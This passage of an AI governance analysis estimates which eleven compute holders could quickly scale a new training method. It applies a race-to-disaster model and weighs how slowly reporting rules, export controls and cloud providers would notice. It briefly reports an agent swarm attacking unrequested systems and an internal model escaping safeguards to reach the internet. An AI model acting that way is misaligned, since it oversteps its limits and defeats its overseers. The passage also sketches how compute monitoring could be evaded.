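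Microsoft, Amazon and the neoclouds also have many chips that suit agents, but they would need a copy of the improved model. Its developer could refuse to share it, or let a cloud company serve it only to paying customers. Once a comparable open-weight model appeared, anyone with spare chips, including Humain, could run agents on it. The lags between closed and open-weight models in 2026 suggest that this model would appear three to ten months after the closed model's release.

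### Eleven holders

To compare holders by the same standard, we can define a sprint as using 10²⁶ FLOP on the new method within 90 days of 5 December 2026, with 30 days to free the chips and adapt the code and 60 days to train. A team that runs its chips at 40% of peak speed would need about 48,000 connected H100e, and a team that runs them at 20% would need about 96,000.

In the column for a published method, everyone can read the full recipe on the first day. In the column for a secret method, the holder's own researchers must first find it, and the holder must then meet the other conditions. The verdicts in this second column rely on the record of past discoveries. Epoch AI argues that many of the most notable ones, including reasoning models, came from the developers with the most compute, though DeepSeek has produced some good ideas with much less compute.

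| Holder | Secret method | Published method | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | yes | yes | It has a long record of new methods, and its leaders could move about 370,000 H100e without breaking customers' contracts. |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | It invented o1 and scaled it up tenfold in four months. Half of its inference chips came to 435,000 H100e a year ago. |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | Most of its compute already goes to research, though it would have to adapt the code to several types of chip. |
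| Meta | yes | yes | It can reassign its own chips, and its Muse Spark model scored within about a point of GPT-5.4 on Epoch AI's index. |
| Microsoft | unlikely | yes | It has plenty of chips, but its in-house team is less mature and more likely to follow than to invent. |
| Amazon | unlikely | borderline | Its team is also less mature, and it might have to rewrite the recipe for its own Trainium chips. |
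| SpaceX | unlikely | yes | It has lost research staff. But even at 11% of peak it would need only 175,000 H100e, and it may have about 750,000 free. |
| CoreWeave, a neocloud | no | no | It has no frontier research team, and its uncommitted chips could deliver only about two-thirds of the FLOP. |
| G42 | no | no | Stargate UAE isn't running yet, and the chips that G42 may have in Minneapolis could deliver only about half of the FLOP. |
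| Humain | no | no | It probably has few chips running, and its team isn't known for training at this scale. |
| ByteDance, a large Chinese firm | borderline | borderline | It may own 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips at one site, enough for a 47-day run at 20% of peak, but that ownership is uncertain and the chips are hard to train on. |

If the method is secret, four holders pass and ByteDance is borderline, but only the holder that found the method could sprint, unless another discovered it independently. If it is published, six holders pass and two are borderline, and all six could be training within weeks of each other.

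Microsoft and SpaceX pass, but their results are the least certain. Microsoft passes because of the size of its fleet and a guess that its in-house team has a tenth of it. It has no completed run of 10²⁶ FLOP to point to, so an analyst who required one would rate it borderline. SpaceX's result depends on Musk's round number for new chips and on its remaining staff. If Musk has overstated the total by a third, SpaceX may have hardly any chips that its tenants aren't using.

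Raising the standard to a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same 60 days would change the list more. At 11% of peak, SpaceX would need about 1.75 million connected H100e. Microsoft's team would fall short with the roughly 370,000 it may have. OpenAI could probably still pass at Abilene, and Anthropic could if its Indiana campus has grown even slightly since December 2025. Google and Meta have enough chips in total, so whether they pass would depend on how many they could connect for one job.

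## What a larger number of capable holders would do to the race

If a developer published a powerful new method, six of the eleven holders could probably start training with it within weeks of each other. If the developer kept it secret, it might sprint alone. Six sprinters seem more dangerous than one because each might skip safety tests to stay ahead of the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns that intuition into a small mathematical model, which separates the number of racers from their hostility and from what they know about one another.

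### A model of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e to a losing team, where e is the hostility between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, a weak team can overtake a much stronger one by skipping them.

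Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se to that team. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

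se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, every team chooses complete safety. With μ = 1 and full hostility, two teams choose s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 1/5, and the chance rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

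| Teams | Hostility (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams or increasing hostility makes the outcome worse in every column. When the teams have no information, the formula depends on hostility (e) and the number of teams (n) only through their product, en, so halving either one has the same effect.

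The race is always safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close, has less reason to gamble. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up. It sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by reducing its own safety enough to overtake it.

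The one exception to the rule about numbers is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams can then reduce the danger. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### Where today's labs differ

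The percentages are not forecasts, because the race model simplifies how labs compete. It has one finish line, while real labs release new AI models every few months and the runner-up still gets customers. Real labs' capabilities are also not independent, since labs hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, and they start with very unequal amounts of compute. Hostility between rivals varies too. SpaceX, for example, earns rent from Anthropic, so it has a financial interest in a rival's success.

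Some of these differences make the race safer than the model suggests, but the model also understates the danger by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. A lab in fifth place could have such an accident. If each holder independently had a 5% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one would be about 10% with two holders and 26% with six.

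The model also leaves out agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest them as a way out of especially dangerous races. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

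### Can a leader pause without losing its lead?

Teams in the model choose a safety level only once, so the model can't show what happens when a lab pauses for a month and then resumes. The effect of a pause depends partly on whether the lab's progress catches up afterward or continues at its old rate.

Suppose a lab has a three-month lead and delays its work for six weeks while its rivals carry on. If chips, money and published ideas determine how far along a lab can be at a given date, the lab will catch up to roughly that point when it restarts, and its lead will recover. If progress resumes at the old rate, the lab will have lost half its lead for good.

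A government that paused everyone would hope that progress resumed at its old rate afterwards, because the pause would then have gained real time. If labs instead caught up, the pause would end in very fast progress, perhaps just as models were becoming dangerous and researchers most needed time to study them.

A pause would probably set a lab back somewhat, even though it would keep receiving chips. The lab would miss the experience of doing training runs, and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP will go better if the lab has already done one of 10²⁷. It would also miss the better AI tools that it would have built and used in its research.

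Whether a legal limit on training leads to a burst also depends on how the limit ends. A limit that stays in force and nobody can evade produces no burst, but it can still erase the leader's advantage. If the law capped training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, all six holders that could sprint with a published method might reach the cap, and the leader couldn't use the rest of its fleet to stay ahead.

Some people expect that researchers under a cap would look for much more efficient methods, a few of which would scale well once the cap was lifted. Sceptics reply that labs already have strong reasons to look for such methods.

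### What earlier pauses suggest

Few technologies have returned quickly to their old trend after an outside interruption. The closest example among several hundred graphs of technological progress is the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947 because the Second World War had moved industry to other work, and progress stayed slow until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once a record-breaking car used one, the record rose very fast for two years and almost reached its old trend, then stalled again.

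Fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators went through similar stalls and jumps, but for technical reasons. Engineers had reached the limits of one design and had to find another. America's ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933 is a less useful test than it should be, because comparable production costs from before and after are missing and Americans drank less after the ban than before it.

Several things could explain why catching up is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules, as happened with genetic engineering in the 1970s. Investors and students move to other fields. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, so those improve more slowly. Even advocates of nuclear power hope for only a tenfold drop in the cost of plants from lighter regulation, far less than the million-fold drop that the trend of the 1960s would imply by now.

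Warship building between the world wars is the most disputed case. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their battleships, and aircraft improved greatly before the limits ended in 1936. The United States entered the war with seven fleet carriers and one small escort carrier. If an escort carrier counts as 0.3 of a fleet carrier, it had the equivalent of 61 fleet carriers by 1945, more than eight times as many. On this reading, the Americans caught up suddenly once they began building in earnest, and Japan was unprepared.

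The objections to this are strong. A war against Japan would have filled American shipyards with or without a treaty. The figures for total naval tonnage, which seem to show a similar jump, mix warships with support vessels and are wrong by a factor of ten in places. The navies of most other great powers show no such pattern.

The more useful lesson may come from how countries behaved under the limits. The United States got better performance out of the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty.

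The historical cases therefore give little reason to expect full catch-up after a long legal ban. They are weaker evidence about a short voluntary delay at one lab, because investors and staff stay and the chips keep arriving. None of the cases involved an input that roughly tripled in a year.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced such a delay on 30 November 2026. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects including alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models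 in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and reached the internet. Anthropic says no incident prompted its own delay.

Anthropic may recover some of the lost time through fleet growth alone. A fleet that grows fourfold a year grows by about 17% in six weeks. A training run that would have taken 100 days on the November fleet would therefore take about 85 on the January fleet, recovering about 15 of the 42 days.

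The forecasting group AI Futures Project thinks the effect on AI progress is even smaller. Its model estimates a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but Anthropic is delaying only one training run while the rest of its research continues.

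Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. This is hard to reconcile with Lifland's estimate. If the delay sets Anthropic back by only days, the company loses little of its lead, and the announcement is weak evidence that a lab will give up its position for safety. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

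One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was a normal gap between training runs, with the chips in use for later stages of training. Another pointed to the staff transfers, which are harder to explain away because a lab that only wanted good publicity could have announced a delay without moving its researchers.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is far shorter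 than the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain.

Lotz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. The second commenter explains why a worried lab might keep going anyway. If it thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, it would expect stopping alone to make the world more dangerous. But every lab can believe this about itself. If six labs did, they would all keep racing, and at least five would be wrong about being the safest.

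### Too many holders or too few

One reason to worry about many holders is that the leader's safety level in the model, Δ/e, falls as the gap between the two best teams, Δ, narrows. With μ = 1, that gap averages 1/(n + 1), which is a third for two teams and a seventh for six, so the leader is on average less than half as cautious with six teams as with two. More holders also mean more places where an accident could happen and more companies that have to join any agreement to slow down.

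However, the leader responds only to the runner-up. If Google led OpenAI by a month and SpaceX was a year behind, SpaceX would put no extra pressure on Google. SpaceX could still have an accident or refuse to join an agreement, and those are better reasons to worry about a sixth holder than the pressure it puts on the leader.

Too few holders would concentrate power. If OpenAI were the only company that could scale up a new method, no outside lab could reproduce its results to check its safety claims. Customers who disliked its terms would have no comparable supplier, and employees who objected would have no similar employer to move to. Its leaders could decide almost alone what the strongest AI would be used for. At SpaceX and Meta, one shareholder already controls most of the votes.

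Competition can also improve safety, through two effects that need more than one capable lab. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in the practice. He also expects well-built AI to be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI.

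Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example also pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are inadequate. A rival with the same inadequate practices would do little to keep other companies in check. Governments can check companies without relying on competition, and they would find it easier to monitor two companies than eleven.

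On balance, going from one capable holder to two or three brings most of the benefit of an outside check, while every added holder brings its own risk of an accident. That favours a small number of holders over one or many. A problem remains, though, because the long lead that gives a lab time to be careful also lets it ignore everyone else.

### Will two labs absorb the rest?

The number of capable holders may fall without anyone planning it. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the world. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their fleets every year while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world total instead grew 2.6-fold a year, its more recent rate, they would reach that share in a little over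 three years.

OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to reach a combined 71% of the world's running AI compute. The labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX had about 20% at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies may have about 9% at the end of 2026. If those groups kept their shares, OpenAI and Anthropic could have the remaining 71% only if nobody else used AI chips for anything, including choosing advertisements. Google also makes its own chips and could sell fewer of them to Anthropic. A combined share of half is more plausible for the two labs.

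Consolidation on that scale would remove some racers. SpaceX already leases much of its fleet to Anthropic, and a startup that wants a large cluster has to outbid labs with far more revenue. Google would remain in the race, and Meta probably would too, because neither has to rent chips. That would likely leave three or four serious racers where there might have been six or more.

The race between OpenAI and Anthropic could become more intense. Epoch AI points out that once the top labs have absorbed the compute that others now use, they can grow only about as fast as total compute production. Any chip that OpenAI got would then be unavailable to Anthropic. Both labs would also have more to lose. Anthropic, for example, would struggle to pay for the compute it has already ordered if its models fell behind.

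In the model, greater hostility between teams could cancel out the benefit of having fewer of them. Four teams with a hostility of 0.5 and two teams with a hostility of 1 both give en = 2, where e is hostility and n is the number of teams. If μ = 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% in both cases.

The two largest fleets may also be close in size, since outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have about the same power capacity by the end of 2026. If so, neither lab would have the comfortable lead that the model predicts, on average, for a two-team race.

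Larger fleets would also make sprints shorter. If each lab had a quarter of the 41 million H100e that may be running at the end of 2026, and moved half its share to a new method, it could do 10²⁷ FLOP in under six days at 40% of peak speed. This assumes that the method can run on scattered clusters. A lab using a million H100e would need 29 days. The losing lab, or a government, would have much less time to react.

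### Governments and the race

If two companies held most of the compute, a government would have more reason to take over AI development and fewer companies to take over. It might fear losing to another country, or fear the companies themselves. Merging is also the main way Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing the number of teams.

Nationalisation would probably not make the race as a whole calmer. If the United States combined its labs into one project, competition between American companies would be replaced by competition with China, and the two governments would probably be more hostile to each other than OpenAI and Google are. The companies would also lose their independence just as the state gained a very powerful tool, so none of them could limit how the military used its models, as Anthropic has tried to do.

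So far the US government has tried to influence the companies without owning them. Amodei writes that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence favours placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and that the White House has agreed an incident hotline with China. He opposes stopping development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows.

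Governments might also restrain each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals would disrupt the project by means such as covert sabotage, cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, physical attacks on data centres. Every state would expect this response and so would be deterred from making such a bid.

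Critics doubt that the threats would work. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that states couldn't agree on clear red lines or monitor them, and that sabotage might not stop a project for long. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is for rivals to see each other's progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if labs became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

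Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, because no superpower would accept a rival gaining an unbeatable lead. In their view, the realistic choice is whether to make those threats more stable. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to avoid sabotage by not discussing it, but it doesn't make a rival's research easier to see.

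MAIM would be especially hard to apply to a sprint on installed hardware. A rival could watch a new data centre being built for a year or more, but a lab could move existing chips to a new method without any construction to observe. The rival would have to notice the change, decide that it mattered and attack within weeks. It might also attack by mistake, because a sprint could look much like any other large training run from outside.

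Physical attacks on data centres can do lasting damage, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed, but they would be harder to use against a larger number of capable holders. If a method needed one giant training run and only two American sites could host it, a rival would know which sites to attack. If six companies could use the method, or if it ran well on scattered clusters, the rival would have to disable dozens of sites at once. An attack on that scale would look much more like the start of a war than a warning.

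## What oversight bodies can see and do in time

To intervene in a sprint, a government would have to know who holds the large clusters, notice that one of those clusters had switched to different work, find out what that work was, and decide whether to stop it. A developer with a million H100e can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. But most reporting deadlines for frontier labs are two weeks or longer, and some duties begin only when a company releases a model.

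### Who knows where the chips are

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report to the federal government any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and any single-site cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make companies report quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the department never finished the rule.

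Most of what federal officials know about clusters now comes from export controls, so they may have better records of chips in Malaysia than of chips in Texas. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. Its November 2026 rule requires exporters to report the advanced chips they send without a licence to American-owned buyers in Malaysia and four other countries, as Morrison Foerster explains.

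An earlier rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), goes further. It made it possible to license some exports of chips like the H200 to China. Exporters applying for these licences must give the bureau lists of the intended remote cloud customers in China, Russia and six other places, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. A regulator would want such a list for every large cluster, but this one covers only the chips sold under these licences, and Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China.

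Nvidia has started to do some of the tracking itself. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and checks their location partly by how long their messages take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so if a signal reaches a chip and back within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by adding delay, but not nearer.

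Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it might not distinguish Colossus 1 from SpaceX's other campuses, which are a little over ten miles away. Even if all 100,000 chips covered were Blackwells, they would make up only about half a percent of the world's AI compute.

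In the European Union, operators of data centres above 500 kilowatts have to report their power capacity and energy use once a year. 500 kilowatts can run fewer than 500 H100e, so the rule covers every site that could matter in a sprint. But the reports don't show how many AI chips a site has or who rents them.

This first step would be the easiest to fix. A large cluster takes many months to build, so even a slowly updated register could be fairly complete before a breakthrough.

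### Compute thresholds and reporting deadlines

A compute threshold is an amount of training FLOP above which a law places duties on a developer. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that a model will pass it. A training run on a million H100e would pass the threshold in about seven hours.

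A company that plans a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP knows in advance that it will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, so its two weeks to notify the Commission begin before training does. The Commission therefore has a fair chance of hearing about a month-long run while it is under way, but a three-day run could end before the Commission hears of it.

Some sprints might not require a notification. The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's further training of its own model as part of the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI applied a new method, such as a new kind of reasoning training, to a model it had already notified, it could argue that no new notification was needed. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A lab that used its new model only inside its own offices in San Francisco could reasonably argue that the duties didn't yet apply.

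Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce the model's risks, and restrict or recall the model in Europe. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are strong, but they apply to models on sale in Europe and don't let the Commission shut down a computing cluster outside the EU.

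California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or have started to, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but starting a very large training run does not count as an incident.

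Large developers must also send California a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that apply before a model is released, but a 29-day run could begin and end between two summaries.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Here too, a safety incident triggers the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours for developers.

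| Duty | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What 1 million H100e could do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or knowing that a model will | two weeks | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| California incident report | discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 days |
| California summary of internal risks | the calendar | normally three months | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
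| California report on a new model | release of the model | due by the release date | no limit, since the developer chooses the date |
| New York incident report (from January 2027) | a safety incident | 72 hours | 10²⁶ FLOP |

Congress has passed no equivalent law. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to a federal testing programme before deployment, so it too would apply mainly at the end of a training run. In the meantime, federal officials make requests case by case. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes an "ad hoc regulatory environment" in which OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few approved customers at the government's request.

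### Satellites, power meters and slower chatbots

Oversight bodies can use satellite images to spot a new data center campus and estimate its computing capacity from the cooling equipment outside, but the images don't show when its workload changes.

Power use reveals slightly more, because a grid operator with a detailed meter might notice a site switching from serving customers to training. A cluster that serves customers is busiest when they are awake, while a cluster on one big training run works around the clock, and its power draw fluctuates as all the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. But batteries can smooth the power draw, and a site that was already training would look much the same after it switched to a new method. Most labs would redirect their research chips first, so the operator would probably miss the first stage of a sprint.

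The public might get an earlier hint if a lab diverted chips from serving customers, because users would notice slower service within days and reporters would ask why. Officials can watch for such slowdowns at no cost. But ordinary shortages also slow service, and a lab that used only its research chips wouldn't affect customers.

### The cloud owner as a checkpoint

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so in principle their cloud providers could warn a regulator of a sprint. A provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. It normally can't read the customer's code or training data, and a customer with a whole cluster usually runs its own job-scheduling software. An attentive provider could probably see that 100,000 chips had switched from serving users to training, but it would struggle to tell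 whether the training used a new method.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because most of the chips may be running inference to produce practice attempts, as in Reflection's Beam run. A developer could produce those attempts on machines that seemed to be serving customers and update the model on a small cluster elsewhere.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report, within 15 days, any whose work could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. It never finalized the rule. Even a final rule would not have required reports on OpenAI or Anthropic, because they are American companies.

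Export controls have since revived part of the idea for Chinese customers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains guidance from May, under which a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates. The November rule applied the same approach to renting compute. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. A data-centre owner in Singapore therefore has to find out who ultimately owns its customers before selling them a significant amount of compute.

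No comparable rule requires Microsoft or Amazon to report when a large American customer changes its workload. Their contracts probably require confidentiality, so a cloud company that volunteered the information could be in breach, and it would be informing on one of its biggest customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also develop models, so a duty to study their customers' workloads would give them a reason to look closely at their rivals' research.

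When one company owns the chips and develops the models, no outside compute provider can act as a checkpoint. Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI had a little over half of the five frontier labs' compute at the end of 2025, nearly all of it on their parent companies' chips. Of the six holders that could probably sprint with a published method, only OpenAI and Anthropic depend mainly on chips owned by other companies. A regulator would need to get information about the other four from the developer, its staff or an inspector.

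### Export licences and the chip bills

The American government has used export licences more than any other power over compute. BIS announced its November rule on the 15th and it took effect on the 19th, a speed few regulators can match. But licences mainly control where new chips go, and new chips usually take at least three months to install. Only the remote-access part of the rule can affect a sprint on machines that are already running, by cutting off Chinese tenants.

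Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarises the three bills:

| Bill | Main provision | Effect on a sprint that starts now |
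|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and targets remote access | could cut off Chinese tenants abroad |
| Chip Security Act | makes the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad | almost none, though it would help in counting chips later |
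| MATCH Act | restricts sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chip-making equipment | none |

A Senate version of the first bill shortened its ban from two years to 18 months, according to an account published in July by Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's main champion. All three bills could still be dropped from the defence act. An earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, passed the Senate but was cut from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare. This time, Faisal reports, House and Senate leaders have already agreed to include the measures.

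The 30-day window would give Congress a say in decisions that the executive branch now makes. It would work well enough for chip shipments, which may spend months in crates. A similar window would be far too slow for supervising training, because a million H100e can perform 10²⁷ FLOP in that time.

None of the three bills would reveal what an American lab is training in the United States. They could make a sprint there slightly easier if chips that Nvidia couldn't sell to China went to American buyers instead.

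### How fast Washington moved on Fable 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against a finished AI model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related, more capable Mythos 5. To ensure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers that day.

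The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the controls on how Anthropic had responded to problems with the release.

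Lifting the restrictions took longer than imposing them. Two weeks after the order, the department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and tell the government about malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement.

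American oversight is not always too slow for a sprint, because the government can stop people from using a model within hours, without a new law or a court hearing. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in the use of export controls.

Officials could act quickly because they knew which model they were worried about. Anthropic had announced it, and had spent weeks testing its safeguards with the government and others before the launch. A model halfway through training may have no public name. It also has no behaviour to object to yet, so officials would have only the large number of FLOP used in training to go on.

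The order also dealt with access to the models. It didn't require Anthropic to stop any training, and the company's other models stayed available. A similar order covering a model still in training could slow the work a good deal, because foreign researchers would lose access to the model, but American staff could continue training it.

The order stood for eighteen days, long enough for a million H100e to perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If officials had frozen one lab by mistake during a real sprint, its rivals could have finished before the freeze was lifted. A government that knows this might hesitate to act, or it might freeze every lab at once on weak evidence. Anthropic said a single narrow trick shouldn't be enough to recall a commercial model, and that applying that standard across the industry would halt new releases. It supports a power to block unsafe releases, but through a process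 that Congress has set out in law.

### A drill: five holders, forty days

Suppose someone publishes a powerful training method on 5 December 2026 (day 0). By day 10, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX have each moved 300,000 H100e to it. Each then starts a 30-day run at 40% of peak speed, which is generous to SpaceX. Each run passes 10²⁵ FLOP within a day of starting, passes 10²⁶ on day 20, and ends on day 40 at about 3 × 10²⁶.

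| Day | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the method appears | everyone |
| 1–10 | labs test the method and free their chips | their own staff |
| 10–14 | the large runs start | landlords of OpenAI and Anthropic may see a change, and users may notice slower service |
| 11 | all five runs pass the EU threshold | nobody outside has to know yet |
| 20 | all five pass California's threshold | nobody, since no report is due |
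| about 24 | EU notifications fall due, if the labs decided on the runs on day 10 | the Commission, if the Act covers the runs |
| 27 | New York's law takes effect | nobody, unless there is an incident |
| 40 | training ends | the labs |
| release | California's report on the new model falls due | the public |

The report in the last row could take a long time to arrive. If the wait is as long as the one before GPT-4's release, the report would come around day 258. California might receive a summary of internal risks sooner, depending on each company's schedule.

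If the Commission received a notification on day 24, it could ask for details. If it did so at once and gave the lab two weeks to answer, it would have the reply on day 38, with two days of training left.

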